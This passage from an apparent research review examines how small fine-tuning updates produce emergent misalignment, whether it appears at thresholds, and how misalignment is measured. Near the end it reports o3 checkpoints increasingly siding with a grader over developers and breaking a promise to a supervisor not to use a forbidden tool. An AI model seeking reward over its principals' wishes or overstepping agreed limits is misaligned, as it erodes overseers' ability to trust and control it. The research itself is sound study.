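Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension kept falling throughout pretraining, even though the tasks weren't part of it, and was lower for the easier tasks. Across existing models of many kinds, larger ones had lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC, but this comparison isn't controlled, because the models also differed in their data and training methods. Still, both results fit the view that pretraining supplies most of what fine-tuning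 uses.

### Getting below rank 1

Morris and colleagues got the count down to 13 with a method called TinyLoRA. An ordinary LoRA adapter can't go that low, since even at rank 1 it trains thousands of numbers for each large matrix. An earlier variant, LoRA-XS, takes the frozen matrix W apart by singular value decomposition, which lists the directions in which W acts most strongly. It keeps the top r of them, in the matrices U, Σ and V, and trains only a small r by r matrix R that recombines them:

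W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

At r = 1 this takes one number per matrix, or 196 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Morris and colleagues used. TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices Pᵢ and trains only the weights vᵢ:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Many matrices can share the same list v. If they all share it and v has only one entry, a single number determines the whole update. The method resembles Li and colleagues' random projection, except that it restricts the update to directions that pretraining has already made important.

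Training 13 parameters this way brought the Qwen model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K. (It is an 8-billion-parameter model in the abstract but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the experiments.) Training just one parameter raised accuracy by about four points.

It is less clear how much the 13 parameters added. The text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but a table of results from training on harder problems gives 88.2%, taken from another group's evaluation, and 91.8% with 13 parameters trained. If the untrained model can score 88% under a different test set-up, much of the 15-point gain may be the model adapting to the prompt and answer format. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters trained and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from training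 them all. The untrained and fully trained scores here also come from the other group.

The result depends heavily on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and they suggest that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that training four or fewer numbers with TinyLoRA changed the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by at most 1.9 points on its two main maths tasks. On Qwen2.5 7B, the same method achieved a large part of ordinary LoRA's gain. This gain appeared mainly when answers were sampled at random. Before training, accuracy was already higher when the model always chose its most likely token, which left less to improve. So the training may have made the model more reliably give answers it already favoured.

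Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the weights may already contain the knowledge needed for the problems, so the update only has to change the style of the answers, for instance towards longer worked solutions. They warn that their findings cover only mathematics.

Zhu and colleagues have since used TinyLoRA on programming, general knowledge and database queries as well as maths. Each finished update contains 3,984 numbers and compresses to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. They tested each trained model on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve pairings, a cautious lower bound on the trained model's accuracy was above the untrained model's score. The largest gain, 25.9 points, came from training on maths and testing on general knowledge.

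This result may not be a real pass on the breadth test, because the graders for both subjects look for the final answer inside the same typesetting command, which draws a box around it. A model that learned from maths to box its answers would score higher on general knowledge without knowing more or reasoning better. Re-marking the answers with a grader that accepts them with or without the box would show how much of the 25.9 points remains.

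### Why reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did much worse than RL with updates this small. With 13 parameters, SFT brought the Qwen model to 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for RL. With 120 parameters, SFT reached 84% and RL reached 95%. Morris and colleagues estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

Their explanation is that a model has to store irrelevant details in SFT but not in RL. RL repeatedly reinforces whatever the right answers have in common, while accidents of wording cancel out over many samples. The useful signal is small and clean, so a small update can hold it. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites the same kind of argument to explain why adapters of minimal rank match full fine-tuning in RL.

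Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that RL's sparse signal only partly explains why small updates work. They trained their small adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answers and a teacher with a larger adapter supplies a target for every token. These targets give the small model far more information than a mark of right or wrong. If small updates work because the signal is sparse, distillation should have done worse than RL, but on maths its rewards were about 10% higher with the same adapter and number of steps.

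In both distillation and RL, the model trains on text it wrote itself. Morris and colleagues' SFT runs used answers from elsewhere, and the researchers say that results may differ when a model trains on its own outputs. The gap could therefore be mostly due to whose text the model learns from. Zhu and colleagues' adapters have about 300 times as many parameters as the 13-parameter update, so their result may not hold at the smallest sizes. Still, anyone who trains a disposition on example answers by doctors or a different model may need a much larger update than the disposition itself requires.

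### From a task to a disposition

Solving word problems is an ability rather than a disposition. Emergent misalignment is a better test of whether a small update can change how a model tends to behave, because the misaligned behaviour appears on topics that the training never mentioned. A single rank-1 adapter can produce it.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction in Qwen2.5 14B's activations that produces misaligned answers when added and reduces them when removed, even in models fine-tuned separately. Drake and Eberstadt note in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) that this direction came from a model fine-tuned with a rank-1 adapter.

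Fine-tuning might have created a direction found in a misaligned model, so Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the ordinary Qwen2.5 14B assistant read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. For each of four topics, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120, that captured most of this difference. The four sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

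Adding these directions to the untouched model at five increasing strengths produced misaligned answers at rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same size produced no misaligned answers.

Nadaf also removed the directions from the activations at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice. The misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions instead. Removing the original directions only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by about a third, so either the finished model had other ways to produce the behaviour or the intervention was too weak to stop it.

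The 0.0% is hard to interpret because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf had required that it keep this narrow behaviour, but the measure of it fell from 0.902 to zero. The experiment may have shown only that a model that can't represent a reckless speaker can't learn to speak recklessly on any topic.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, by how far each head pushed the model towards that copy's misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies.

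They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced. Misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing five random heads from the same layers changed little. The test used only nine questions, so these figures are rough. But five of the 576 heads accounted for a large part of the misalignment, even though training had used adapters throughout the network.

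### Is it one direction?

Different kinds of bad advice may all push a model in the same direction, which would help explain how a tiny update can change so much. Nadaf measured three published models fine-tuned on different bad advice and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap in Qwen2.5 32B. They compared the directions from models fine-tuned on insecure code and on medical, financial and sports advice. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others whatever the text, and two unrelated directions can look similar because both partly align with these high-variance directions. After correcting for this, the similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other five pairs. The correction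 lowered the similarity between the finance and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

So the disagreement is partly about how to measure similarity, though the two studies also used models of different sizes and mostly different training methods. Drake and Eberstadt's intervention tests agree with their geometric results. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction cut its misalignment from about 21% to 10%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model had no effect. Moving a direction between two models that shared only their pretraining had a real but small effect, producing misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The 32B model seems to contain a family of related directions, and different kinds of bad data seem to involve different ones.

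The two studies also differ on prevention. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 32B model's activations away from the misaligned direction throughout training on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. Nadaf had instead set the activations' component along the misaligned direction to zero. Training can compensate for a steady push, and the compensation may remain when the push stops.

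### Fewer parameters, broader change

Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32B model on insecure code with adapters of different ranks and found that its conduct changed more when training could adjust fewer parameters.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code when asked for code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

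Four further runs of full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.34% misaligned answers, compared with 3.41% for rank-32 adapters. The smallest adapter changed the model's general behavior the most, even though it learned the least about writing insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-1 adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so the easiest way to lower the training loss is to strengthen a character the model already has, one who would write such code among other things. A larger adapter can learn to write the code without strengthening that character. This fits the finding by Soligo and colleagues that a narrow solution takes a larger weight change than a general one.

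The size of the weight change doesn't explain the difference between adapters and full fine-tuning. When Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty that kept the fully fine-tuned weights close to their starting values, misalignment stayed near zero.

The pattern did not appear everywhere. The table comes from one run per rank, and the same series on the 7B and 14B models stayed at about 2% or below at every rank. Every rank-64 adapter also reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, so the high-rank models had more parameters and had also learned the task more thoroughly. When the training data was openly bad medical advice, the number of parameters made little difference. The 32B assistant gave misaligned answers 25.1% of the time after adapter training and 22.1% after full fine-tuning. The table is good evidence that a small update can produce a broad change, but not that smaller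 updates generally do.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to one response

Parameter counts describe an update before anyone uses the model. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much the update does on a particular prompt. In a transformer, each layer reads a running list of numbers, x, and adds its output to it. Nuti and colleagues run the fine-tuned model and, at every layer, also compute what the pretrained layer would have added to the same x:

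pretraining part: PTCₗ = f_pre(xₗ)

fine-tuning part: FTCₗ = f_fine(xₗ) − f_pre(xₗ)

The two parts add up exactly to what the fine-tuned layer does. TuCo, short for tuning contribution, sums each part over all the layers at the last token of the prompt and compares their sizes:

TuCo = ‖Σ FTCₗ‖ / (‖Σ PTCₗ‖ + ‖Σ FTCₗ‖)

TuCo is 0 if fine-tuning adds nothing on this prompt and approaches 1 if fine-tuning accounts for nearly everything. If the summed pretraining part has size 90 and the summed fine-tuning part has size 10, it is 0.1.

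To check that the fine-tuning part affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a constant between 0.75 and 1.25. In Llama 2 13B, multiplying it by 1.25 increased agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. TuCo was higher on chat prompts than on web text, and separated the two almost perfectly in most of the nine models tested. It fell on prompts designed to get round safety training, and was usually lower still on the ones that succeeded. Measuring TuCo in the context test could help explain why a trained behaviour disappears under a new framing. A drop would suggest that the update was contributing less there, and no change would suggest that it was contributing something different.

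Comparing only the two models' final outputs can give a different answer. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts made of many example refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the difference between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' final states at first shrank while TuCo rose, indicating that the fine-tuned layers were contributing more.

A low TuCo doesn't guarantee a small effect, however. Nuti and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the two models' final states can be:

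distance ≤ L · M · (1 + K)ᴸ · β / (1 − β)

L is the number of layers, M is the largest output of a pretrained layer, and K measures how sharply a layer's output can respond to a change in its input. β is the largest share that fine-tuning's accumulated contribution reaches at any layer. The limit shrinks to zero with β, but later layers can amplify a small early change. In a model with 32 layers and K = 1, the factor (1 + K)ᴸ is about four billion, so the limit allows a large difference even when β is tiny.

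TuCo also measures size without regard to direction. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, full fine-tuning moved the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did, but only the rank-1 model became misaligned.

### Does a small update mean a shallow change?

An update of 13 numbers need not be superficial, because a few trained numbers can still move every weight a long way. Training so few numbers limits only the directions in which the weights can move, and that may be a mild restriction in a model with many good solutions.

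A short update can also select something complicated that the pretrained model already contains. Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, and the frozen matrices determine what each setting does. Zhu and colleagues don't count those matrices towards the length of an update, since anyone who has the pretrained model can recompute them. The 26 bytes that hold these numbers are meaningful only with that particular model. Program length in bits also depends on the particular model.

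Some evidence suggests that the behaviour in emergent misalignment is already present in this sense before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and from these alone could predict how aligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards. Nadaf's directions also predate the harmful training, but they came from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so either pretraining or assistant training could have produced them.

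The share of the weight change that lies along a disposition's directions isn't a reliable measure of their importance either. In the published misaligned models, Nadaf's persona directions accounted for 0.3% of the total weight change. Subtracting that part left the misalignment in place, and blocking weight changes along those directions during training made almost no difference (26.6% misaligned against 26.7%). Yet adding the same directions to the activations had produced misalignment in nearly half of the answers. Nadaf's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights in other directions, which then produce the same activations. The number of directions in a model's activations is therefore not the same as the number of parameters needed to move along them.

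The most serious problem is that intrinsic dimension, like program length, depends only on the score on one task. One solution might let the model solve word problems and leave its other behavior unchanged, while another lets it solve the same problems but makes it careless about everything else. If a random slice with d = 200 contains either solution, the intrinsic dimension is at most 200.

A low parameter count suggests that the pretrained model already had most of what it needed to produce the behaviour. These results don't show that small updates make deep changes, since the Qwen model with 13 trained parameters may have learned little more than to write longer answers in the expected format.

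### Measuring the intrinsic dimension of a disposition

A better experiment would keep Li and colleagues' method but replace the task score with the four tests. For the model that should admit uncertainty, the score can again be how much more often it hedges on wrong answers than on right ones.

The experimenter trains the model on medical questions with d = 1, 4, 13, 50, 200 and so on up to full fine-tuning, using several random projections at each size. The learning rate should be chosen on the medical questions alone, since tuning it on the four tests would turn them into training tasks. For each test, the result is the smallest d that achieves 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

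| Test | Gap before training | Gap after full fine-tuning | Target | Smallest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2 points | 42 points | 38 points | 40 |
| Breadth: coding tasks | 2 | 32 | 29 | 60 |
| Context: one-line answers | 1 | 21 | 19 | 900 |
| Duration: last ten of fifty steps | 0 | 10 | 9 | 20,000 |
| Retraining: after customer-service training | 2 | 22 | 20 | full fine-tuning only |

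A study that used only the medical questions would report an intrinsic dimension of 40, but on these numbers, 40 parameters would not give the model a disposition that lasted through a long task or further training. If full fine-tuning failed a test, the smallest d for that test would be undefined, and the experimenter should report it as undefined rather than use 90% of a failing score as the threshold.

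The comparison needs a few controls. Further training should update all the weights in every model, because otherwise the small updates might survive only because the later training was restricted too. Models of different d should also be compared at the same training loss, given Drake and Eberstadt's results. Testing a model that has the behaviour only because of a prompt would show which tests a model can pass by playing a role. And because RL and SFT gave such different results for maths, the whole series should be run with both, including a version of SFT on the model's own answers.

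The three views of fine-tuning predict different results. If the trained behaviour is a thin layer, the smallest d for retraining should be far larger than the smallest d for medical questions. If training selects a character, the breadth test should need at most slightly more parameters than the medical questions, and possibly fewer. If fine-tuning teaches only format and style, the model might use the phrase everywhere at a very low d while the gap stays near zero. The experimenter should publish the full curves, because the smallest d alone would not reveal a case like Drake and Eberstadt's, in which the broad behaviour appears at a small d and fades as d grows.

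Training the models would be feasible. Twelve sizes, five projections and four learning rates make 240 runs, fewer than the 400 in Aghajanyan and colleagues' search for each model and dataset, though today's models are much larger. Most of the extra work would be scoring the fifty-step tasks.

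## Whether the change comes at a threshold or by degrees

Researchers who look for the smallest update that produces a behaviour assume that the behaviour appears at a definite point. If it does, a developer can find that point and stop training before reaching it. If the behaviour grows gradually, a model that passes every test at step 100 may already be misbehaving, but too rarely for the tests to detect.

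A threshold here is a short stretch of training that changes behaviour far more than earlier stretches of the same length. Most of the evidence on whether thresholds exist comes from studies of emergent misalignment, because researchers have tested many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as the misalignment developed.

### A sudden turn in a rank-1 adapter

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim of a threshold. To get a cleaner case than the original insecure-code models, they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The financial and sports sets had 6,000 examples each. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent.

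One version used a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter can add only one direction to a layer's output, so researchers can follow that direction through training and see when it changes course. If vₜ is the direction at step t, the test compares where it was five steps earlier with where it will be five steps later, both measured from vₜ:

c(t) = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

A direction that moves in a straight line gives −1, because its earlier and later positions lie on opposite sides of its current one. A right-angled turn gives 0, and doubling back gives +1.

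Turner and colleagues found that the adapter changed direction within a narrow window of training steps, with a corresponding jump in misalignment. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the transition as visible both in the trained weights and in how misalignment scales. It also calls such transitions "an established empirical phenomenon".

It seems premature to conclude from a sharp turn in the weights that the model's behavior changes at a threshold. Scaling up an adapter is a sensible way to find out what its direction does before its effect is strong enough to show at ordinary scale. But users see the model with the adapter at ordinary scale, where its behavior could still change gradually.

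### The attempt to reproduce it

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao and colleagues looked for the same signature in Qwen2.5 14B. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the sequence in the opposite order. They did this with a single rank-1 adapter and with a larger set of rank-32 adapters.

The model quickly became misaligned. In the first phase, the rank-1 adapter turned sharply at around step 200, but misalignment didn't jump there. In later phases, the measure of turning rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradients didn't reliably predict changes in behaviour either. So a turn in the adapter isn't a reliable sign that behaviour is changing, at least in this model.

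Rao and colleagues also seemed to find a threshold in the other direction. Five steps of training on safe advice (40 examples) were enough to realign a misaligned model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the lasting protection from safe training largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The experiment doesn't show why length mattered so much. One possibility is that longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 safe examples provided more training than 40 risky ones.

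The negative result comes from one model and mostly from one kind of advice, and the misalignment rate is based on eight questions with 50 sampled answers each. It shows that the signature can fail, but it doesn't rule out a real transition in the models Turner and colleagues trained.

### How a steady push can look sudden

Suppose every training step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a misaligned answer. The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)), so each step multiplies the odds by about 1.1. The model starts with a misalignment rate of 1%, and a tester samples 50 answers at each checkpoint.

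| Training step | True rate | Average number misaligned in 50 answers | Range in about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5 | 0–2 |
| 23 | 9% | 4.6 | 1–9 |
| 46 | 50% | 25 | 18–32 |
| 69 | 91% | 45.5 | 41–49 |
| 92 | 99% | 49.5 | 48–50 |

The first 23 steps raise the rate by 8 percentage points and the next 23 raise it by 41, though the training is the same throughout. A tester who checks only at steps 0, 46 and 92 will see roughly 0, 25 and 50 misaligned answers and could reasonably report that the model changed abruptly.

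The early part of the curve is the hardest to measure. At step 10 the true rate of misaligned answers is 2.7%, and a sample of 50 answers contains none about a quarter of the time. Finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Telling 1% from 2.7% fairly reliably takes about 1,000 answers at each checkpoint.

The rates in Nadaf's experiment with persona directions have roughly this shape. They stayed near zero for the two weakest pushes and then climbed to nearly half.

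Whether the change looks sudden also depends on the horizontal axis. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on narrow sets of bad data and found that misalignment usually rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. If misalignment in such a run were plotted against training steps, a smooth relation between loss and misalignment would look like a jump.

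Averaging across test questions can make sudden changes look gradual. If eight questions each flip from harmless to harmful answers in a single training step, the first at step 10, the next at step 20 and so on up to step 80, the overall share of harmful answers rises by 12.5 percentage points every ten steps and appears to climb steadily.

### Cut-offs, judges and questions

The usual cut-off, which counts coherent answers scoring below 30 out of 100 for alignment as misaligned, can create a threshold by itself.

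Suppose the average alignment score starts at 90 and falls by one point per step, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 around that average. Answers that score below 30 count as misaligned. After 40 steps the average has fallen to 50, but only 2% of answers are misaligned. Over the next 30 steps that share rises to 84%. With a cut-off of 50, the same jump would appear 20 steps earlier.

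The exact scoring rule can change the measured misalignment rate more than one would expect. In *Position*, Gupta and colleagues re-scored a fixed set of answers from a model trained on legal advice. The misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. The gap was this large because judges often give round-number scores. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each possible score gave 32.71% under either rule. For a model trained on odd aesthetic tastes, replacing one judge with another moved the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. A developer who changed judges halfway through a training run could mistake such a shift for a change in the model.

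The questions can hide a change altogether. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues and colleagues introduced EMERGE, a benchmark with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They measured how far fine-tuning moved each behaviour as a share of the room it had left to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 60% of cases before training, a shift of 0.31 would take it to about 72%.

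EMERGE tested eight open models trained on thirteen datasets, and also gave each model the eight questions that most studies use. On those questions, the models' average score was 0.00 after training on insecure code and 0.00 after training on one set of flawed maths answers. But EMERGE's own tests found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination after the insecure code and 0.31 in deception after the maths. Someone relying on the eight questions would have concluded that neither dataset had yet pushed the models past a threshold.

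The usual questions track the overall size of the effect, but they are least informative at low and moderate rates, where models with similar scores differed most in what had changed. Anyone looking for a threshold has to examine those rates. EMERGE can't show when a change began, because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset once and tested it at the end.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) also reports a change that general questions did not reveal. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, some of them for poisonous fish dishes. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, whatever the share of poisonous recipes. They did give misaligned answers to questions that mentioned fish or the sea, and did so more often as that share rose.

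### Does the task come first and the misalignment later?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports what looks like a threshold partway through training. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, tested checkpoints every few steps, and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, the two stayed level until step 8 and then separated sharply. By then, the model trained on insecure code had already acquired 93% of the skill of writing it. The average across the seven runs that became misaligned was also 93%.

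They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that stopping early avoids it. This is useful practical advice but weaker evidence of a threshold, because they place the onset of misalignment at the checkpoint where the difference between the twins becomes statistically significant. They scored 720 completions per checkpoint, and with ten times as many they would probably have detected the difference at an earlier checkpoint. Two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in random seed had their last "safe" checkpoints at steps 24 and 12.

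There is also a way for misalignment to appear late without any threshold. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. They varied the number of examples, the learning rate, the length of training, the adapter rank and more. Then they converted each rate with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1). On that scale the results fell close to a straight line:

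Φ⁻¹(rate on another topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

The intercept α and slope β depended on the topic pair but were similar across most of the models. For unsafe advice and sycophancy together, the line explained at least 90% of the variance in each of the fourteen topic pairs in the main comparison. Training for longer mostly moved a model further along the line.

A straight line on this scale looks quite different in ordinary percentages. Here are two invented topics with the same slope of 0.8, one close to the training topic (α = −0.8) and one distant from it (α = −2.5):

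| Rate on the training topic | Rate on the close topic | Rate on the distant topic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 7% |
| 99% | 86% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 49% |

The rate on the distant topic seems to change very little until the model has nearly mastered the training task. It then climbs steeply, while the score on the training task barely moves. Schreiber and Goldstein observed this pattern, which can occur without a separate moment when a narrow habit becomes a broad one.

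Their results with medical advice fit this explanation fairly well. Their test questions are about harm and safety, which are closer to reckless medical advice than to code, and with medical training, misalignment appeared on average 39% of the way through learning the task. The match is only suggestive because they measured the average score of an answer, not how often a behaviour occurred.

The line Mukherjee and colleagues found has exceptions. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of 0.16 between extreme sports and medicine, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. When the researchers predicted each model's unsafe advice from a line fitted to the other four, the typical prediction explained 67% of the variance, compared with 94% for sycophancy. Restricting training to three layers also changed the slope between medical and do-it-yourself advice, which was 0.63 for the first three layers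 and 0.37 for the last three. A developer can therefore limit how far unsafe advice spreads, but adjusting the length of training has little effect on this.

The line also doesn't show whether the rates changed gradually during training, since both could jump together at step 200 and still fall on it. But it does count against a threshold for breadth alone, at which a model that was bad at one thing suddenly becomes bad at everything.

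Schreiber and Goldstein also suggest a threshold in model size, because fine-tuning on insecure code consistently misaligned only two of their twelve models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all twelve, and EMERGE found no clear relation between size and susceptibility among its eight models, which have at most 70 billion parameters. The apparent threshold at 200 billion probably reflects how weakly insecure code affects these models.

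The change also probably doesn't occur at a fixed number of examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a bad-advice dataset produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while training on another 5% produced only 20%.

### Fading with distance

If a trained behaviour spreads by degrees, it should weaken gradually as questions get further from the training topic. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the base model's representation of each test question was from the centre of its representations of the training data. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

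Political views shift in a similar way. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then asked them directly about politics and about broader views of the world, and gave them a task that measures gender bias. The political shift was weaker on questions further in meaning from the training conversations, but it still affected the models' behaviour on the gender-bias task.

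The effect can extend to topics far from the training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about economics and found matching shifts on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. One would expect this on the persona view, since people's politics and tastes tend to go together. It doesn't conflict with the other two studies, because a behaviour can weaken as topics become less similar to the training data and still be noticeable on very different ones.

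These gradients make it harder to say when a disposition has become broad. A model's behaviour might change on 90% of medical questions, 40% of legal ones and 5% of questions about friendship, so the result of the breadth test would depend on which questions the tester chose. Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because a model might adopt a new persona more often on topics that resemble its fine-tuning data.

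### Growth over a reinforcement learning run

Most of these experiments used short fine-tuning runs on a narrow set of examples. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead studied four checkpoints from one long RL run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They asked whether the model was learning to do what users and developers want or what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its responses in training. Both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

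Their method creates a conflict. They train a copy of the model on synthetic documents (generated news articles, memos and the like) which state, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They train another copy on documents that state the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers single, leadership double) − logit R(grader prefers double, leadership single)

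where logit means log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues chose log-odds because a raw difference in rates shrinks when a habit is already close to 0% or 100%, which would hide a strong tendency.

They repeated this for three coding habits and six pairs of authorities, making 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. The gap in favour of the grader generally grew over the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and EU law, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever was in the documents.

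They also tested a choice with more at stake. The model promises a supervisor not to use a tool, then finds it can't finish the job without it. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for a late checkpoint were 87% and 9%. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the growth.

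This is good evidence that a disposition strengthened during training, but it doesn't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. The researchers report the promise-breaking test for only two checkpoints and the coding habits for four. The coding results are averages over 14 evaluations, and they could hide a jump between any two checkpoints. Among the individual evaluations, the rise was nearly continuous on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises.

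### Telling a real transition from an apparent one

A better experiment would start with a measurement that doesn't saturate. At each checkpoint, the experimenter can record the log-probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of harmful and harmless answers to the same questions. These change even when the model almost never writes the harmful answer, so they show changes during the part of training where 50 samples show none. They also require no judge or cut-off, because the answers are fixed in advance. The experimenter should still sample answers, since a harmful answer can become more probable without the model ever giving it.

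If training pushes the model steadily, as in the table, the log-odds of misalignment rise in a straight line. A real transition would appear as a bend in that line. Suppose a model's misalignment rate goes from 5% to 50% in five steps. That adds 2.9 to the log-odds, while five steps at the earlier pace would have added 0.5. An experimenter could easily detect this difference with checkpoints at every step and about 1,000 answers at each, but the two explanations would be hard to distinguish with checkpoints 50 steps apart.

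The experimenter should choose several hundred questions before training, then plot the results for each one as well as the average. If most of the curves bend at the same training step, something general has changed in the model. If they bend at different steps, starting with the questions closest to the training data, the model is changing topic by topic.

Researchers should then repeat the run with new seeds, with the examples in a different order, and at half the learning rate. Jumps caused by an unusual batch or a peak in the learning rate should move or vanish. A real transition in the model should recur at about the same training loss, even if it takes twice as many steps. Matching the length of good and bad answers, as Rao and colleagues eventually did, removes another source of false jumps.

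With a rank-1 adapter, experimenters can also test directly whether the turn causes the change in behaviour. They take the adapter from just before the turn and from just after it, scale both to the same size, and run the model with each. If the turn matters, only the later adapter should produce misaligned answers. If both produce them at similar rates, the direction was already there before the turn, and further training only made it stronger.

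## Whether the amount or the kind of training data decides

Two datasets of the same size can change a model by very different amounts, as the data selections in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* did. The effects of training meant to improve a model's behavior vary just as much, and the most detailed account of this is about blackmail.

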